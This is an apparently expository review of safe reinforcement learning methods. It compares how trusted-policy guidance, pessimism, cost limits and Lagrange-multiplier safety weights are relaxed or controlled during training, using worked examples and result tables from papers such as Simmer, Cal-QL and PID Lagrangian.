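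Yu and colleagues compared different schedules, which few others in this field do. On four simulated tasks in which two robotic hands pass or throw an object to each other, they ended the guidance after 40,000, 60,000 or 80,000 iterations, or kept it throughout. The linear schedule that ended at 40,000 performed well most consistently, while keeping the guide to the end gave less consistent results. This supports relaxing reliance on a guide. But 40,000 was the earliest end point they tried, so the results don't show how early is too early to end the guidance.

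Reducing the guidance gradually also mattered. An older schedule that cuts the guided steps in fixed stages, without the random draw, often led to large swings or sharp drops in performance. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the learner suddenly having to act in parts of the episode that the guide used to handle.

When Yu and colleagues switched off the budget check and kept the schedule, reward was about the same, but the cost took longer to come within the limit. The check shortened the unsafe period at the start but did not remove it. Each result comes from three random seeds. They also ran a finished policy on a real arm and hand, but all the learning was in simulation.

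### Adjustable penalties for departing from the trusted policy

A learner can also keep full control and pay a penalty for acting differently from a person or policy it trusts. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, use such a penalty for robot arms that learn while a human operator watches and takes over when needed. Their method, SiLRI, trains the robot's policy to minimise

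(−value + λ × squared distance from the human's action) / (1 + λ)

where value is the predicted future reward. At λ = 1 the two terms have equal weight, and at λ = 0.3 imitation has 23% of the total weight.

A neural network learns a separate λ for each situation. It raises λ when the squared distance is above 6s + 0.1 and lowers it when the distance is below that threshold, where s measures how much the human's own actions vary in that situation. The threshold is 0.4 when s is 0.05 and 1.3 when s is 0.2. The robot therefore has to stay close to the human's actions where people act consistently, as when they pick up an object. It has more freedom where people hesitate or try different things, as when they hang a decorative knot on a small hook.

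In two tasks for which Zhao and colleagues plotted λ, its average quickly rose above 1 because the untrained policy was far from the human's, and later settled near 0.3. It fell because the robot's actions came within the tolerance, not because of a preset schedule.

In an experiment on closing a bin, imitation sped up early learning but later did harm if its weight λ did not decline. With λ fixed at 0.5, the robot learned as fast as with the adaptive weight and could do the task alone after about 10 minutes, but its success rate later dropped as more imperfect human actions entered the data. Without imitation, the robot took about 13 minutes longer than with the full method to reach a similar level. In the knot task, a method that only imitated fell to a 40% success rate as poor interventions accumulated, while SiLRI reached a stable 100% after an hour.

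These experiments measure success and speed, and don't count unsafe actions. For safety, Zhao and colleagues relied on limits to the arm's movement and on a human operator. The operator also began cautiously, completing the task in the first three to five episodes, and was then supposed to step in only after repeated serious mistakes. The researchers found that frequent help made the robot dependent on it.

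Language-model training uses a similar penalty. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) subtracted from the reward β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. In some runs they multiplied β after each update by 1 + 0.1e, where e is the relative difference between the measured divergence and a target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the target is 8 and the measured value is 12, e is clipped from 0.5 to 0.2, so β rises by 2%, and doubling it takes 35 such updates. They adjusted β so that runs with different random seeds would end at comparable distances, and did not intend it to start high and fall. The rule can also react too late. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the model moved so far from the original that the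 penalty came to dominate, and the reward fell midway through training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes a KL penalty as typical for learning from human feedback, while *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several papers from 2025 that report better performance without one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests a schedule that relaxes the penalty by dividing β by the number of the training round. This clearly beat a constant β, but periodically making the current model the new reference worked better still.

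### Pessimism carried over from recorded data

Many trusted policies come from offline learning, in which a learner studies a fixed set of records without acting. It can't test actions missing from the records, so offline methods often predict low future reward for them. This keeps the learner from choosing an untested action because it overestimates the reward. In offline-to-online learning, the learner then begins to act and collect new data, and the same pessimism can help or hinder it. The experiments on this question concern pessimism about reward, not safety, but they directly test whether a cautious start leads to a better final policy.

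Too much pessimism can make a learner abandon a good policy. Suppose the trusted action is worth 10, but the pessimistic estimate is 2. If the learner tries a new action and finds that it is worth 5, it switches to that action and performs worse until it corrects its estimate of the trusted one. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, observed this pattern in a robot that had to pick up and place an object. Its success rate dropped when it began to act, then recovered while its value estimates rose to a realistic level.

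Nakamoto and colleagues' method, Cal-QL, limits this pessimism. Offline training no longer pushes an estimate down once it is below the value of the behaviour in the records. If that behaviour is worth 6 in the example, the estimate for the trusted action stays around 6, and the new action no longer looks better. They compared Cal-QL with other methods on 11 simulated tasks involving mazes, kitchens and robotic hands. Scores go up to 100, and regret, measured over the whole online phase, runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

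| Method | Pessimism once the learner acts | Score before | Score after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | kept | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| The same, then a standard learner | dropped at once | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| Cal-QL | kept, with a floor | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |
| Standard learner given the old records | never used | none | 23 | 0.86 |

The first two methods had the same average score before they acted, so comparing them best shows the effect of relaxing the pessimism. Dropping it at once gave less than half the average score of keeping it. The effect varied greatly by task. In two medium-sized mazes the final score was 98 either way, but in one of the kitchen tasks it was 75 with pessimism and 0 without. The floor helped most when the records covered a narrow range of behaviour, and made little difference with broad records because the estimates were already realistic.

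Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, were more favourable to dropping pessimism. They studied learners that discard the old records once they begin to act. On a kitchen task, the success rates of two standard offline methods fell to almost 0% and never recovered. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a downward spiral in the learner's value estimates. The learner updates its estimates for the situations it visits using its estimates for the actions that might come next. Offline training has made many of those far too low, so the low values spread to behaviour that was good. Keeping the old records prevented the collapse, but continued pessimistic training on them slowed learning and led to a worse final policy.

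Their method, WSRL, uses a short cautious phase instead. The offline policy acts unchanged for the first 5,000 steps, then a standard learner without pessimism takes over, starting from the offline policy and value estimates. These steps supply data on familiar behaviour under current conditions, so the learner can correct its estimates before they do damage. WSRL learned faster and reached higher final performance than earlier methods, including those that kept the old records.

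This result seems to contradict the second row of the table, where dropping pessimism was harmful. But WSRL also started mostly from Cal-QL's more realistic estimates, averaged over more networks and updated them more often, so the two results don't isolate the effect of the 5,000 steps. Together, the results suggest that a learner can drop its pessimism quickly if its value estimates are already realistic.

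Gradually loosening the constraint is not a complete solution either. *PROTO* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of keeping a learner close to its offline behaviour on nine simulated walking and running tasks. A constant constraint held back performance, and so did one that weakened over time, because it started too strict. This is direct evidence against starting as strictly as possible and relying on later loosening to make up for it.

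PROTO instead penalises the distance from the learner's own most recent policy. If the penalty lets the policy move by about one unit per round, the policy can be ten units from its starting point after ten rounds, even though the penalty's strength stays the same. A penalty tied to the original policy would still keep it within about one unit. Li and colleagues prove that the gap to the best policy shrinks towards zero over the rounds if errors in the value estimates average out. With a fixed constraint, part of the gap can remain forever. Li and colleagues also report better results than earlier methods. But PROTO's penalty does not measure safety, and a series of small steps can lead far from a safe policy.

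More recent methods vary the strength of the constraint with the situation. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (2025) notes that using one coefficient everywhere makes stability and speed hard to balance, even if the coefficient falls over time. It instead adapts the constraint to each state, as SiLRI does with its weight on imitation. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. The original model makes minimal corrections to the current model's outputs, and training pulls the current model towards the corrected versions. The constraint therefore tightens when the outputs get worse and relaxes when they improve. On dialogue and programming tasks, this led to substantially higher rewards while training remained stable, even though the model ended up far from the original.

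## Simmer: raising the permitted cost in steps

Simmer, from Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues' *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), first trains a learner under a strict cost limit and then raises the limit in steps to its real value. It uses no trusted policy, unlike SOOPER and RBGA, which keep the limit constant and vary how often a trusted policy acts.

The Simmer paper reports that learners with a low limit usually had smaller bursts of cost during training. It hypothesizes that such a learner quickly finds out which actions are extremely unsafe. An episode with a cost of 20 breaks a limit of 10 but not a limit of 25, so a learner with a strict limit gets a warning earlier. By the time the limit rises, the learner should already avoid the worst actions.

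### The remaining budget as an input

Simmer gives the policy one extra input, the remaining budget z. It starts at the cost limit d, and every step subtracts the cost just incurred:

z₀ = d, zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ

(The full version also divides by a discount factor at each step.) If z is still at least 0 when the episode ends, the episode stayed within the limit.

Sootla and colleagues show why a policy may need this number with the example of a robot that can reach its goal by two paths through a hazardous area. Suppose the limit is 25 and the paths cross halfway. The first path costs 20 before the crossing and 3 after it, and the second costs 3 before and 20 after. Both are safe, with a total of 23, but a robot that switches from the first path to the second incurs 40. The robot's position at the crossing is the same whichever way it came, so position alone isn't enough to determine which exits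 are safe. The policy also needs z, which is 5 if the robot came by the first path and 22 if it came by the second.

SOOPER and the method of Yu and colleagues also use the remaining budget, z, but to choose between two policies. In Simmer, the policy's own actions depend on it. This idea comes from *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), which addresses constraints that must hold in every episode and not just on average. Costs are never negative, so once z drops below 0 it stays there. Sauté therefore replaces the reward with a fixed penalty whenever z is negative, and any ordinary learning algorithm can then solve the problem. Because the constraint applies to every episode, the average cost tends to end up below the limit. *SPiDR* (2025), which uses Sauté to train robot policies in simulators, mentions this extra conservatism but warns that it may not be enough if the simulator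 is wrong.

The extra input should also make it easier to raise the limit. A learner trained with a limit of 10 has practised acting with any remaining budget up to 10, so when the limit becomes 15, only the budgets between 10 and 15 are new. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses varied budgets for a related reason. It trains a model on the recorded learning histories of other policies and draws a new budget at random for each history, because histories with one fixed budget contain no examples of how behaviour should change when the starting budget is small.

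### Three ways to move the limit

The simplest way to raise the permitted cost is on a fixed schedule, such as 10, 15, 20 and 25, with a set number of training rounds (epochs) at each level.

PI Simmer corrects a schedule by feedback, using proportional-integral control, the method that CAP's rule is named after. After each epoch it calculates the error, which is the scheduled limit minus the measured cost, and changes the working limit by

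K × (latest error) + Kᵢ × (sum of recent errors)

Suppose the scheduled limit is 15, the measured cost is 25, K is 0.01 and Kᵢ is 0.005. The error is −10, so the limit falls by 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. If the cost is 25 again in the next epoch, the errors sum to −20 and the limit falls by 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

PI Simmer also clips each change to a maximum size, so that one bad epoch can't move the limit far. Clipping causes a problem known as wind-up. After 20 epochs at a cost of 25, the sum has reached −200 and the formula gives a change of −1.1. If the maximum is 0.5, the limit falls by only 0.5, but the sum keeps getting more negative. When the cost drops to 10, the formula still gives −0.9, and it would take more than 30 safe epochs to give an increase. To counter this, the controller adds back a fraction of the amount the last clip removed, which is 0.6 in this example. It also smooths the error,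 so that it responds to trends and not to every fluctuation.

Q Simmer learns when to move. It treats the possible limits as the rungs of a ladder and uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each move from the points it earns. After every epoch it can go down a rung, stay or go up, and it receives these points:

| Measured cost | Lower the limit | Keep it | Raise it |
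|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly above the limit | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Near the limit | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clearly below the limit | −1 | 1 | 2 |

In the experiments, the scheduler picks the move with the highest estimated value 95% of the time and a random move otherwise. It keeps these estimates for each level of the cost limit, regardless of the latest cost, so a bad epoch affects the next decision only by shifting an estimate, with a learning rate of 5%. When the cost is near the limit, raising the limit earns the same reward as keeping it, so a learner that barely stays within the limit may still be given a higher one.

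Later methods also use feedback to adjust the limit. In *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), once reward and cost have settled, the working limit moves in proportion to the gap between the desired limit and the average cost, so it rises when the learner is safer than required. *Safety Modulation* (2025) instead starts with a permissive limit and lowers it.

### A pendulum that must stay safe in every episode

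Sootla and colleagues tested both feedback rules on a simulated pendulum that has to swing upright from one side, because passing through certain angles on the other side incurs a cost. The cost limit applied to each individual episode, and the baseline was Sauté with a constant limit.

Both rules had considerably fewer episodes with a violation than the baseline, and violations were rare after an initial burst. Sootla and colleagues present these results only as curves, so the size of the reduction is hard to state exactly. PI Simmer did better than Q Simmer, but it had more information because it was given a schedule set in advance, while Q Simmer had to learn when to raise the limit.

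The controller needed careful tuning. With heavy smoothing, it did not respond to isolated violations, and they kept occurring. A large Kᵢ made the limit swing sharply and then left the controller stuck at its maximum change, where it could no longer react. Without protection against wind-up, it was always stuck, and violations increased.

On the same pendulum with a limit on the average cost, adding z as an input mattered more than raising the limit gradually. A standard learner with an adjustable safety weight had trouble converging, while the same learner with z as an input had almost no violations of the average limit. The rising limit reduced violations further, but once it reached its final value of 35, the violation rate was about the same as without the schedule. Sootla and colleagues conclude that PI Simmer and Q Simmer can be redundant for average constraints.

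### Safety Gym: how much of the saving is arithmetic?

The most detailed results come from six Safety Gym tasks and use the fixed schedule, without either feedback rule. The limit rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5, once every 200 epochs. The baseline was PID Lagrangian with a constant limit of 25, which uses a controller to adjust a safety weight. Simmer used the same algorithm plus the budget input and the schedule. The returns and costs in the table are from the end of training, and the last three columns cover all of training. An episode has 1,000 steps, so the average training cost can be compared directly with the limit.

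| Task | Return, Simmer | Return, constant | Final cost, Simmer | Final cost, constant | Training cost per 1,000 steps, Simmer | Training cost, constant | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25.2 | 26.2 | 24.6 | 25.6 | 17.7 | 25.1 | 29% |
| PointButton1 | 10.4 | 10.5 | 24.4 | 24.0 | 18.3 | 25.6 | 29% |
| PointPush1 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 25.9 | 23.6 | 17.7 | 22.8 | 22% |
| CarGoal1 | 24.0 | 27.5 | 25.3 | 22.7 | 17.8 | 25.5 | 30% |
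| CarButton1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 26.0 | 25.0 | 18.1 | 25.5 | 29% |
| CarPush1 | 8.0 | 6.7 | 17.6 | 19.4 | 14.4 | 20.1 | 28% |

Simmer cut the cost of training by 22 to 30%, and it did so by permitting less cost. Its four equally long stages had limits of 10, 15, 20 and 25, which average 17.5, or 30% below the baseline's limit of 25. A learner that simply used up its limit at every stage would show the same reduction. Most of the measured costs are within a few per cent of 17.5 for Simmer and 25 for the baseline. Relative to its average limit, Simmer's training cost was slightly higher than the baseline's in five of the six tasks, so there is no sign that the schedule made the learner better at keeping to a limit.

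The learner still incurred less cost while learning, and its final policy could use the full budget. A constant limit of 17.5 would reduce the cost as much, but it would also restrict the final policy, and stricter limits tend to lower reward. *HASARD* (2025), which presents a set of tasks for learners that see through a camera, found lower rewards under stricter limits, though the size of the loss varied by task. A more informative comparison would run the same four stages in reverse order, with the same average limit. Sootla and colleagues didn't try this.

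Returns were mostly similar for the two methods. The clearest exceptions were CarGoal1, where Simmer did worse, and CarPush1, where it did better. Returns varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 for both methods on CarGoal1. Sootla and colleagues also tuned one of the controller's gains separately for each method. The chosen gains differ on PointGoal1, CarGoal1 and CarPush1, so tuning could explain both exceptions. It is unlikely to explain the lower training cost, which also fell by 22 to 29% on the three tasks where the gains were the same.

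Simmer's final policies were no safer than PID Lagrangian's, as one would expect, because both methods had the same cost limit by then. Sootla and colleagues write that Simmer generally outperforms PID Lagrangian on safety costs as well as cost rates, but its final cost was lower in only two of the six tasks.

They acknowledge that Simmer uses data less efficiently, since it in effect learns a series of policies. With 53,248 steps per epoch, the learner takes about 32 million steps to reach the real limit. The 30% saving assumes that both methods train for the same number of steps. If a learner with a constant limit reached an equally good policy in less than about 70% of the steps and then stopped, it would incur less total cost.

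A low starting limit doesn't prevent early accidents, because an untrained policy hasn't yet learned to keep to a limit, whether it is 10 or 25. Sootla and colleagues found that a lower starting limit made the initial burst of violations smaller, but they see no way to eliminate it without further assumptions about the environment.

### Does a rising limit lead to a better final policy?

OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, an independent benchmark page, allows a closer comparison because it includes Simmer with a controller and Sauté with a constant limit, and both have the budget input. Each ran on 14 tasks with a limit of 25 for 10 million steps. The page gives final rewards and costs but no totals for training.

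With the learning algorithm PPO, Simmer had a higher reward than Sauté on 10 of the 14 tasks and a lower final cost on 11. Most of the differences are small relative to the spread. The clearest gain was for a simulated two-legged walker, whose reward was 3,188 with Simmer and 2,411 with Sauté, at costs of 17.1 and 18.9. On all four tasks in which a robot has to press buttons, both methods ended with a negative reward, so neither had learned anything useful.

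With a different algorithm, TRPO, Simmer again had the higher reward on 10 tasks, partly because it used more of the permitted cost. On a four-legged robot, for example, reward rose from 2,508 to 3,019 while cost rose from 8.0 to 16.5, still well under the limit. CAP's running robot had also gained reward by operating closer to its cost limit.

### A growing safe region, compared with constant ones

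*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) compared a rising setting with several constant ones, which the Simmer experiments did not do. The setting is the size of a safe region around a robot's upright pose, measured by height and tilt. When the robot leaves the region, a pretrained recovery policy takes over and steadies it. Under the rising setting, the region grows linearly during training, so the learner gradually gets more freedom. The table gives the final reward and the number of falls in training, averaged over ten runs.

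| Size of the safe region | HalfCheetah: reward, falls | Ant: reward, falls | Go1: reward, falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 25% of maximum | 3,053, 1,400 | 990, 4 | 2,852, 2,010 |
| Constant, 50% | 2,272, 3,487 | 1,322, 8,233 | 5,409, 390 |
| Constant, 75% | 3,154, 5,038 | 724, 17,854 | 5,558, 813 |
| Constant, 100% | 3,904, 3,746 | 469, 25,700 | 5,817, 1,466 |
| Growing linearly to 100% | 3,855, 15 | 2,698, 866 | 5,509, 830 |

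The growing region is about half the maximum size on average, so the 50% row is the fairest comparison. For HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, the growing region led to far fewer falls and a much higher reward than the 50% setting. Average strictness can't explain this difference, so the order clearly mattered. This is stronger evidence for a cautious start than Simmer's Safety Gym results.

For Go1, a model of a commercial four-legged robot, the constant 50% region had fewer than half as many falls as the schedule and almost the same reward. Daneshmand and colleagues conclude that the schedule's benefit on Go1 is avoiding the search for the right constant. The smallest region had the most falls on Go1, at 2,010. As with the doubled safety weight in SafePILCO, a stricter setting wasn't reliably safer. For Ant, the smallest region was very safe, but the robot learned little.

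The shape of the schedule also mattered. In a separate test on Ant, linear growth led to 1,058 falls and a reward of 2,938, and logarithmic growth did about equally well. Growth in four jumps led to 5,796 falls and a reward of 1,601. This fits the unstable learning that Yu and colleagues saw when a guide was withdrawn in stages. Simmer's fixed schedule has three jumps, so a smoother rise might be worth trying. But the Ant test used a safe region with a recovery policy rather than a cost limit, and all of these results come from simulation.

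### Choosing the order of the safeguards

Simmer's closest predecessor changes the safeguards around the learner. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) compare this to teaching a child to ride a bicycle, first with training wheels, then with a parent ready to catch the child, and later with only knee and elbow guards. In their method, a program called the teacher has a set of interventions, each made up of trigger states and a rule for moving the learner, called the student, from those states to safety. The teacher switches to the next intervention once the student's return is high enough and its rescues are rare enough.

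If the trigger states completely surround the unsafe ones, the student can't reach an unsafe state without being rescued first. The final policy must also be safe without the teacher. After the teacher leaves, a failure can happen only where the student used to be rescued or where a rescue failed. Turchetta and colleagues therefore require that the permitted rescues and failures together not exceed the number of failures the original task allows.

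The teacher trains one student after another and adjusts its plan by Bayesian optimisation to find the best sequence and the thresholds for switching. In one experiment, students learned to land a simulated spacecraft inside a funnel-shaped safe zone that was either narrow or wide. The results are averages over ten students.

| Safeguard | Final return | Successful landings | Failures in training |
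|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, then wide | 233.8 | 88.4% | 1.6 |
| Narrow throughout | 183.0 | 72.4% | 1.0 |
| Wide throughout | 210.6 | 81.4% | 3.4 |
| None | 236.3 | 90.1% | 1,228.8 |

The safeguards prevented almost all the failures, whatever their order, and loosening them improved the final policy. The narrow funnel made the task easier to explore, but the student saw much less of it. Learning was slower in the wide funnel, which was more realistic. The teacher could have chosen the opposite order, so the result is reasonable evidence for starting strict on this task. The plan also worked for students with noisy sensors (2.95 failures in training) and students with a simpler network (2.2).

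In a second experiment, students crossed a grid with dangerous lakes. The best plan at first put a rescued student back one step, and later used a harsher reset that sent it back to the start. Students who had only the harsher reset didn't explore enough to find the goal, and those who had only the milder one came to rely on being able to recover from mistakes.

Simmer chooses its limits while a single learner trains, so it suits a new task better than Turchetta and colleagues' method, which needs earlier students (30 for the grid) but can then reuse the plan. *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning* (Toonen and Simão, 2025) avoids the need for earlier students by letting a learner gain experience in safer environments before it enters dangerous ones. The paper first uses a fixed order of environments, then one that adapts to each learner's performance.

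*Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) also changes the tasks and keeps the cost limit fixed. Its method begins with tasks on which the learner incurs little cost, moves on to tasks with a high reward, and finally moves toward the target tasks. On three navigation problems with a cost limit of zero, it had the lowest total excess cost during training among the methods that learned to reach the goals safely.

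They then removed the safety-first phase on a task in which a robot pushes a box. Excess cost during training rose only slightly, but several of the five runs ended with an unsafe policy. Removing the high-reward phase as well led to the highest excess cost of all the versions. Starting with safe tasks therefore improved the final policy more visibly than it reduced excess cost during training, although progress was slow when the learner stayed with safety alone for too long.

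## Lagrange multipliers: a weight that starts low and follows violations

Simmer raises the cost limit in steps and sets the safety weight with a Lagrange multiplier. Lagrange multipliers are the most common automatic safety weights, and they usually start at or near zero. The learner therefore pursues reward at first with almost no regard for cost, and becomes cautious only after it breaks the limit. This makes the multiplier method an example of learning without a cautious start.

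### From the constraint to the update rule

Let J_R be a policy's average reward per episode and J_C its average cost. The constrained problem is to maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d. The Lagrangian combines the two into one expression,

L = J_R − λ(J_C − d), with λ ≥ 0

Suppose we choose the λ that minimizes L for each policy. If the policy is over the limit, raising λ keeps lowering L, so L has no lower bound. If the policy is within the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0 (or at any λ if the cost is exactly at the limit), where it equals the reward. The policy with the highest minimized L is therefore the feasible policy with the highest reward.

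An algorithm can't solve for λ exactly at every step, so it moves λ a little in the direction that lowers L. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), which gives

λ ← max(0, λ + step × (J_C − d))

Meanwhile, the learner updates its policy to increase J_R − λJ_C. If the process converges with λ above zero, the cost equals the limit, and raising the limit by one unit would increase the reward by roughly λ.

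Proofs that this process converges usually require λ to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that this means the agent goes through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

### Why the weight overshoots

λ, like CAP's κ, follows the sum of all past excesses, so it keeps rising while the cost is over the limit, even if the cost is falling fast. It then stays high until enough rounds under the limit have cancelled the earlier excess.

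For example, suppose a weight of 5 keeps the cost steady. In each round, the cost rises by 2 for every unit the weight is below 5 and falls by 2 for every unit it is above 5. The cost starts at 45, and its limit is 25. The weight starts at 0 and is updated with a step size of 0.2. In each round the algorithm measures the cost, updates the weight and then improves the policy. The last two columns add a proportional term, explained below.

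| Round | Cost, plain rule | Weight, plain rule | Cost, with proportional term | Weight, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 4.0 | 45 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 47 | 8.4 | 35 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 40 | 11.4 | 27 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 27 | 11.9 | 23 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 14 | 9.6 | 22 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 5.5 | 23 | 4.4 |
| 7 | 3 | 1.1 | 24 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 11 | 0 | 25 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 21 | 0 | 25 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 31 | 1.2 | 25 | 5.1 |
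| 11 | 39 | 3.9 | 25 | 5.1 |
| 12 | 41 | 7.1 | 25 | 5.0 |

Under the plain rule, the weight peaks in round 4, when the cost has almost reached the limit. The cost then drops to 3, far lower than necessary, and the weight falls to zero. With no penalty left, the cost climbs back over the limit and the cycle repeats.

In continuous time, the example follows the same equation as a mass on a frictionless spring. The further the cost is from the limit, the harder the rule pulls it back, but nothing slows it down as it passes the limit. Real learning has some friction, which depends on the shape of the reward and cost functions, so the swings may die out. Still, Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation, or overshoot that settled slowly, in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried.

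### Adding proportional and derivative terms

The plain rule is the integral part of the controllers that CAP and PI Simmer are based on. Stooke and colleagues add the other two parts of a full proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

λ = K_P × (current excess) + K_I × (sum of excesses) + K_D × (recent rise in cost)

with a floor at zero. The proportional term raises the weight as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and withdraws that increase as the cost comes down. In the spring equation it acts as friction. With K_P = 0.3 in the example, the weight is 10 after the first measurement instead of 4, and the cost settles near 25 within eight rounds.

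The derivative term responds to a rising cost even if the cost is still under the limit, so it can act before a violation. It doesn't respond to a falling cost, so it doesn't slow the decrease.

Stooke and colleagues tested the proportional term on four Safety Gym tasks with a wide range of step sizes K_I, averaging four runs per setting. The term reduced the total excess cost during training for step sizes below 0.1; above that, the integral term dominated. A large K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but it lowered the reward because the weight swung between its extremes from one update to the next, and the learner could not work steadily on the task. With a moderate K_I and a proportional term, the weight stayed fairly steady and the reward remained high.

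In one test of the derivative term, they raised the limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 on one task and from 50 to 100 on another. With the derivative term, the cost rose more gradually after the change and overshot the new limit less. A controller of this kind could therefore reduce the bursts of cost caused by Simmer's steps.

Other researchers have had mixed results with PID control. *Sauté RL* reports no significant difference between PID and the plain rule, even after considerable tuning. On its car navigation task, the average cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the worst 1% of training episodes had costs above 83 with PID and above 64 without.

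Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Safety-Gymnasium*, a successor to Safety Gym, that PID learners spent less of their training far above the limit. But their final policies were over the limit on 11 of the 26 tasks, compared with 7 under the plain rule. PID control can make training steadier, but its gain settings need to suit the task.

### ADRC: estimating what else is moving the cost

ADRC (active disturbance rejection control) is meant to reduce this dependence on tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* applies it to the multiplier by estimating how much everything other than the weight affects the cost. Suppose the current weight should have lowered the cost by 5, but the cost fell by only 1. The algorithm attributes the difference of 4 to a disturbance, such as the learner's pursuit of reward, and raises the weight to counteract it.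 The algorithm's cost target also tightens gradually toward the real limit.

The result is closer to PID than this description may suggest. If k₁ and k₂ are the two gains and ω is the speed at which the estimate adapts, then

- the proportional gain is k₁ + ωk₂,
- the integral gain is ωk₁, and
- the derivative gain is k₂ + ω.

ADRC is a PID controller when its target is a constant limit and ω is constant. During training, however, the target moves and the algorithm recalculates ω from how abruptly the cost has been changing, so the gains adjust to the task.

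The table shows PPO results averaged over five runs. A violation is a training episode whose cost exceeds the limit, which was 25, judging by the figures.

| Task | Violations, plain rule | Violations, PID | Violations, ADRC | Average cost, plain rule | Average cost, PID | Average cost, ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 90% | 85% | 50% | 84 | 69 | 34 |
| CarCircle | 47% | 53% | 21% | 34 | 31 | 19 |
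| RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% | 54 | 49 | 30 |
| RacecarPush | 58% | 71% | 47% | 36 | 50 | 29 |

ADRC had the fewest violations on all four tasks, while PID did worse than the plain rule on two of them. But ADRC's average cost was still over the limit on three tasks, so better control of the weight did not make training safe. The violation percentages are also easy to misread, because the limit applies to the average cost. A learner that used its budget exactly, with costs spread evenly around 25, would exceed 25 in about half its episodes. A much lower rate means the learner is not using its whole budget.

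This happened when the paper replaced the multiplier rule in RCPO, an older Lagrangian method, on two simulated robots with speed limits. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, training violations fell from 18% to 0%, and the final policy's reward fell from 2,297 to 1,642. On a hopping robot, violations fell from 38% to 3%, and the final reward fell from 1,555 to 1,249. The hopper comparison is fairer to ADRC because the older rule's final policy, with a cost of 37.5, got its reward by breaking the limit. On HalfCheetah, both final policies were within the limit on average, and the safer training came with a 29% lower reward. All figures are averages of three runs.

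ADRC also remains sensitive to one of its gains. The paper varied k₁ with PPO on CarPush, a task in which a car pushes a box:

| Multiplier rule | Violations in training |
|---|---|
| ADRC, k₁ = 1 | 86% |
| ADRC, k₁ = 0.1 | 16% |
| ADRC, k₁ = 0.01 | 43% |
| PID | 67% |
| Plain rule | 46% |

At k₁ = 1, ADRC was worse than both older rules. The other gain, k₂, made almost no difference on this task, as violation rates stayed between 15 and 16% when it was varied over a hundredfold range. On RacecarGoal, ADRC beat both older rules at every tested value of either gain, so the paper's claim of robustness holds on that task but not in general.

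Some of the variation may be chance. ADRC with PPO had violations in 50% of episodes on CarButton in the main experiment, but in 94% in a later experiment that removed parts of the method one at a time. On CarPush, it had violations in 42% of episodes in the main experiment, but in 16% with the best gain in the table above. Differences this large within one method make it hard to rank settings from one result each.

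### Does the starting value matter?

The spring example suggests a partial answer. If the weight starts at 5, the value that keeps the cost steady, the excess cost in the first burst totals 32 instead of about 60, but the second burst totals about 50 with either start. The right starting value makes the first violations less severe but does nothing about the oscillation, because the rule moves the weight away from 5 as soon as the measured cost is 45. Stooke and colleagues note that with real learners, too, λ may drift away from its ideal final value even if it happens to start there, because the policy improves only partially between updates.

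Standard software nevertheless starts the multiplier low. Ji and colleagues use an initial value of 0.001 for most of their single-agent Lagrangian methods and 0.00001 for the multi-agent one. They write that a higher value leads to safer exploration but may interfere with the task, while a lower one delays the search for safe policies. This explanation of their settings is plausible, but they don't present it as an experimental result.

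The delay can be long. Their single-agent methods update λ using Adam, whose steps hardly depend on the size of the error, with a learning rate of 0.035. If a task needs a weight of 1, λ takes about 29 updates to reach it from 0.001. With one update per batch of 20,000 steps, the learner takes about 570,000 steps, or 570 episodes of 1,000 steps, before the penalty is strong enough. Starting with a weight of 1 would avoid this delay.

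To start with a high weight, a designer would have to know what counts as high, which depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the weight needed to enforce the limit 10 times as large. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost part of each policy update so that it is as large as the reward part when λ = 1. Learning proceeded almost identically when they multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. They note that earlier theory offers little guidance on the starting value and that rescaling makes λ = 1 an obvious choice, but they still started at 0.

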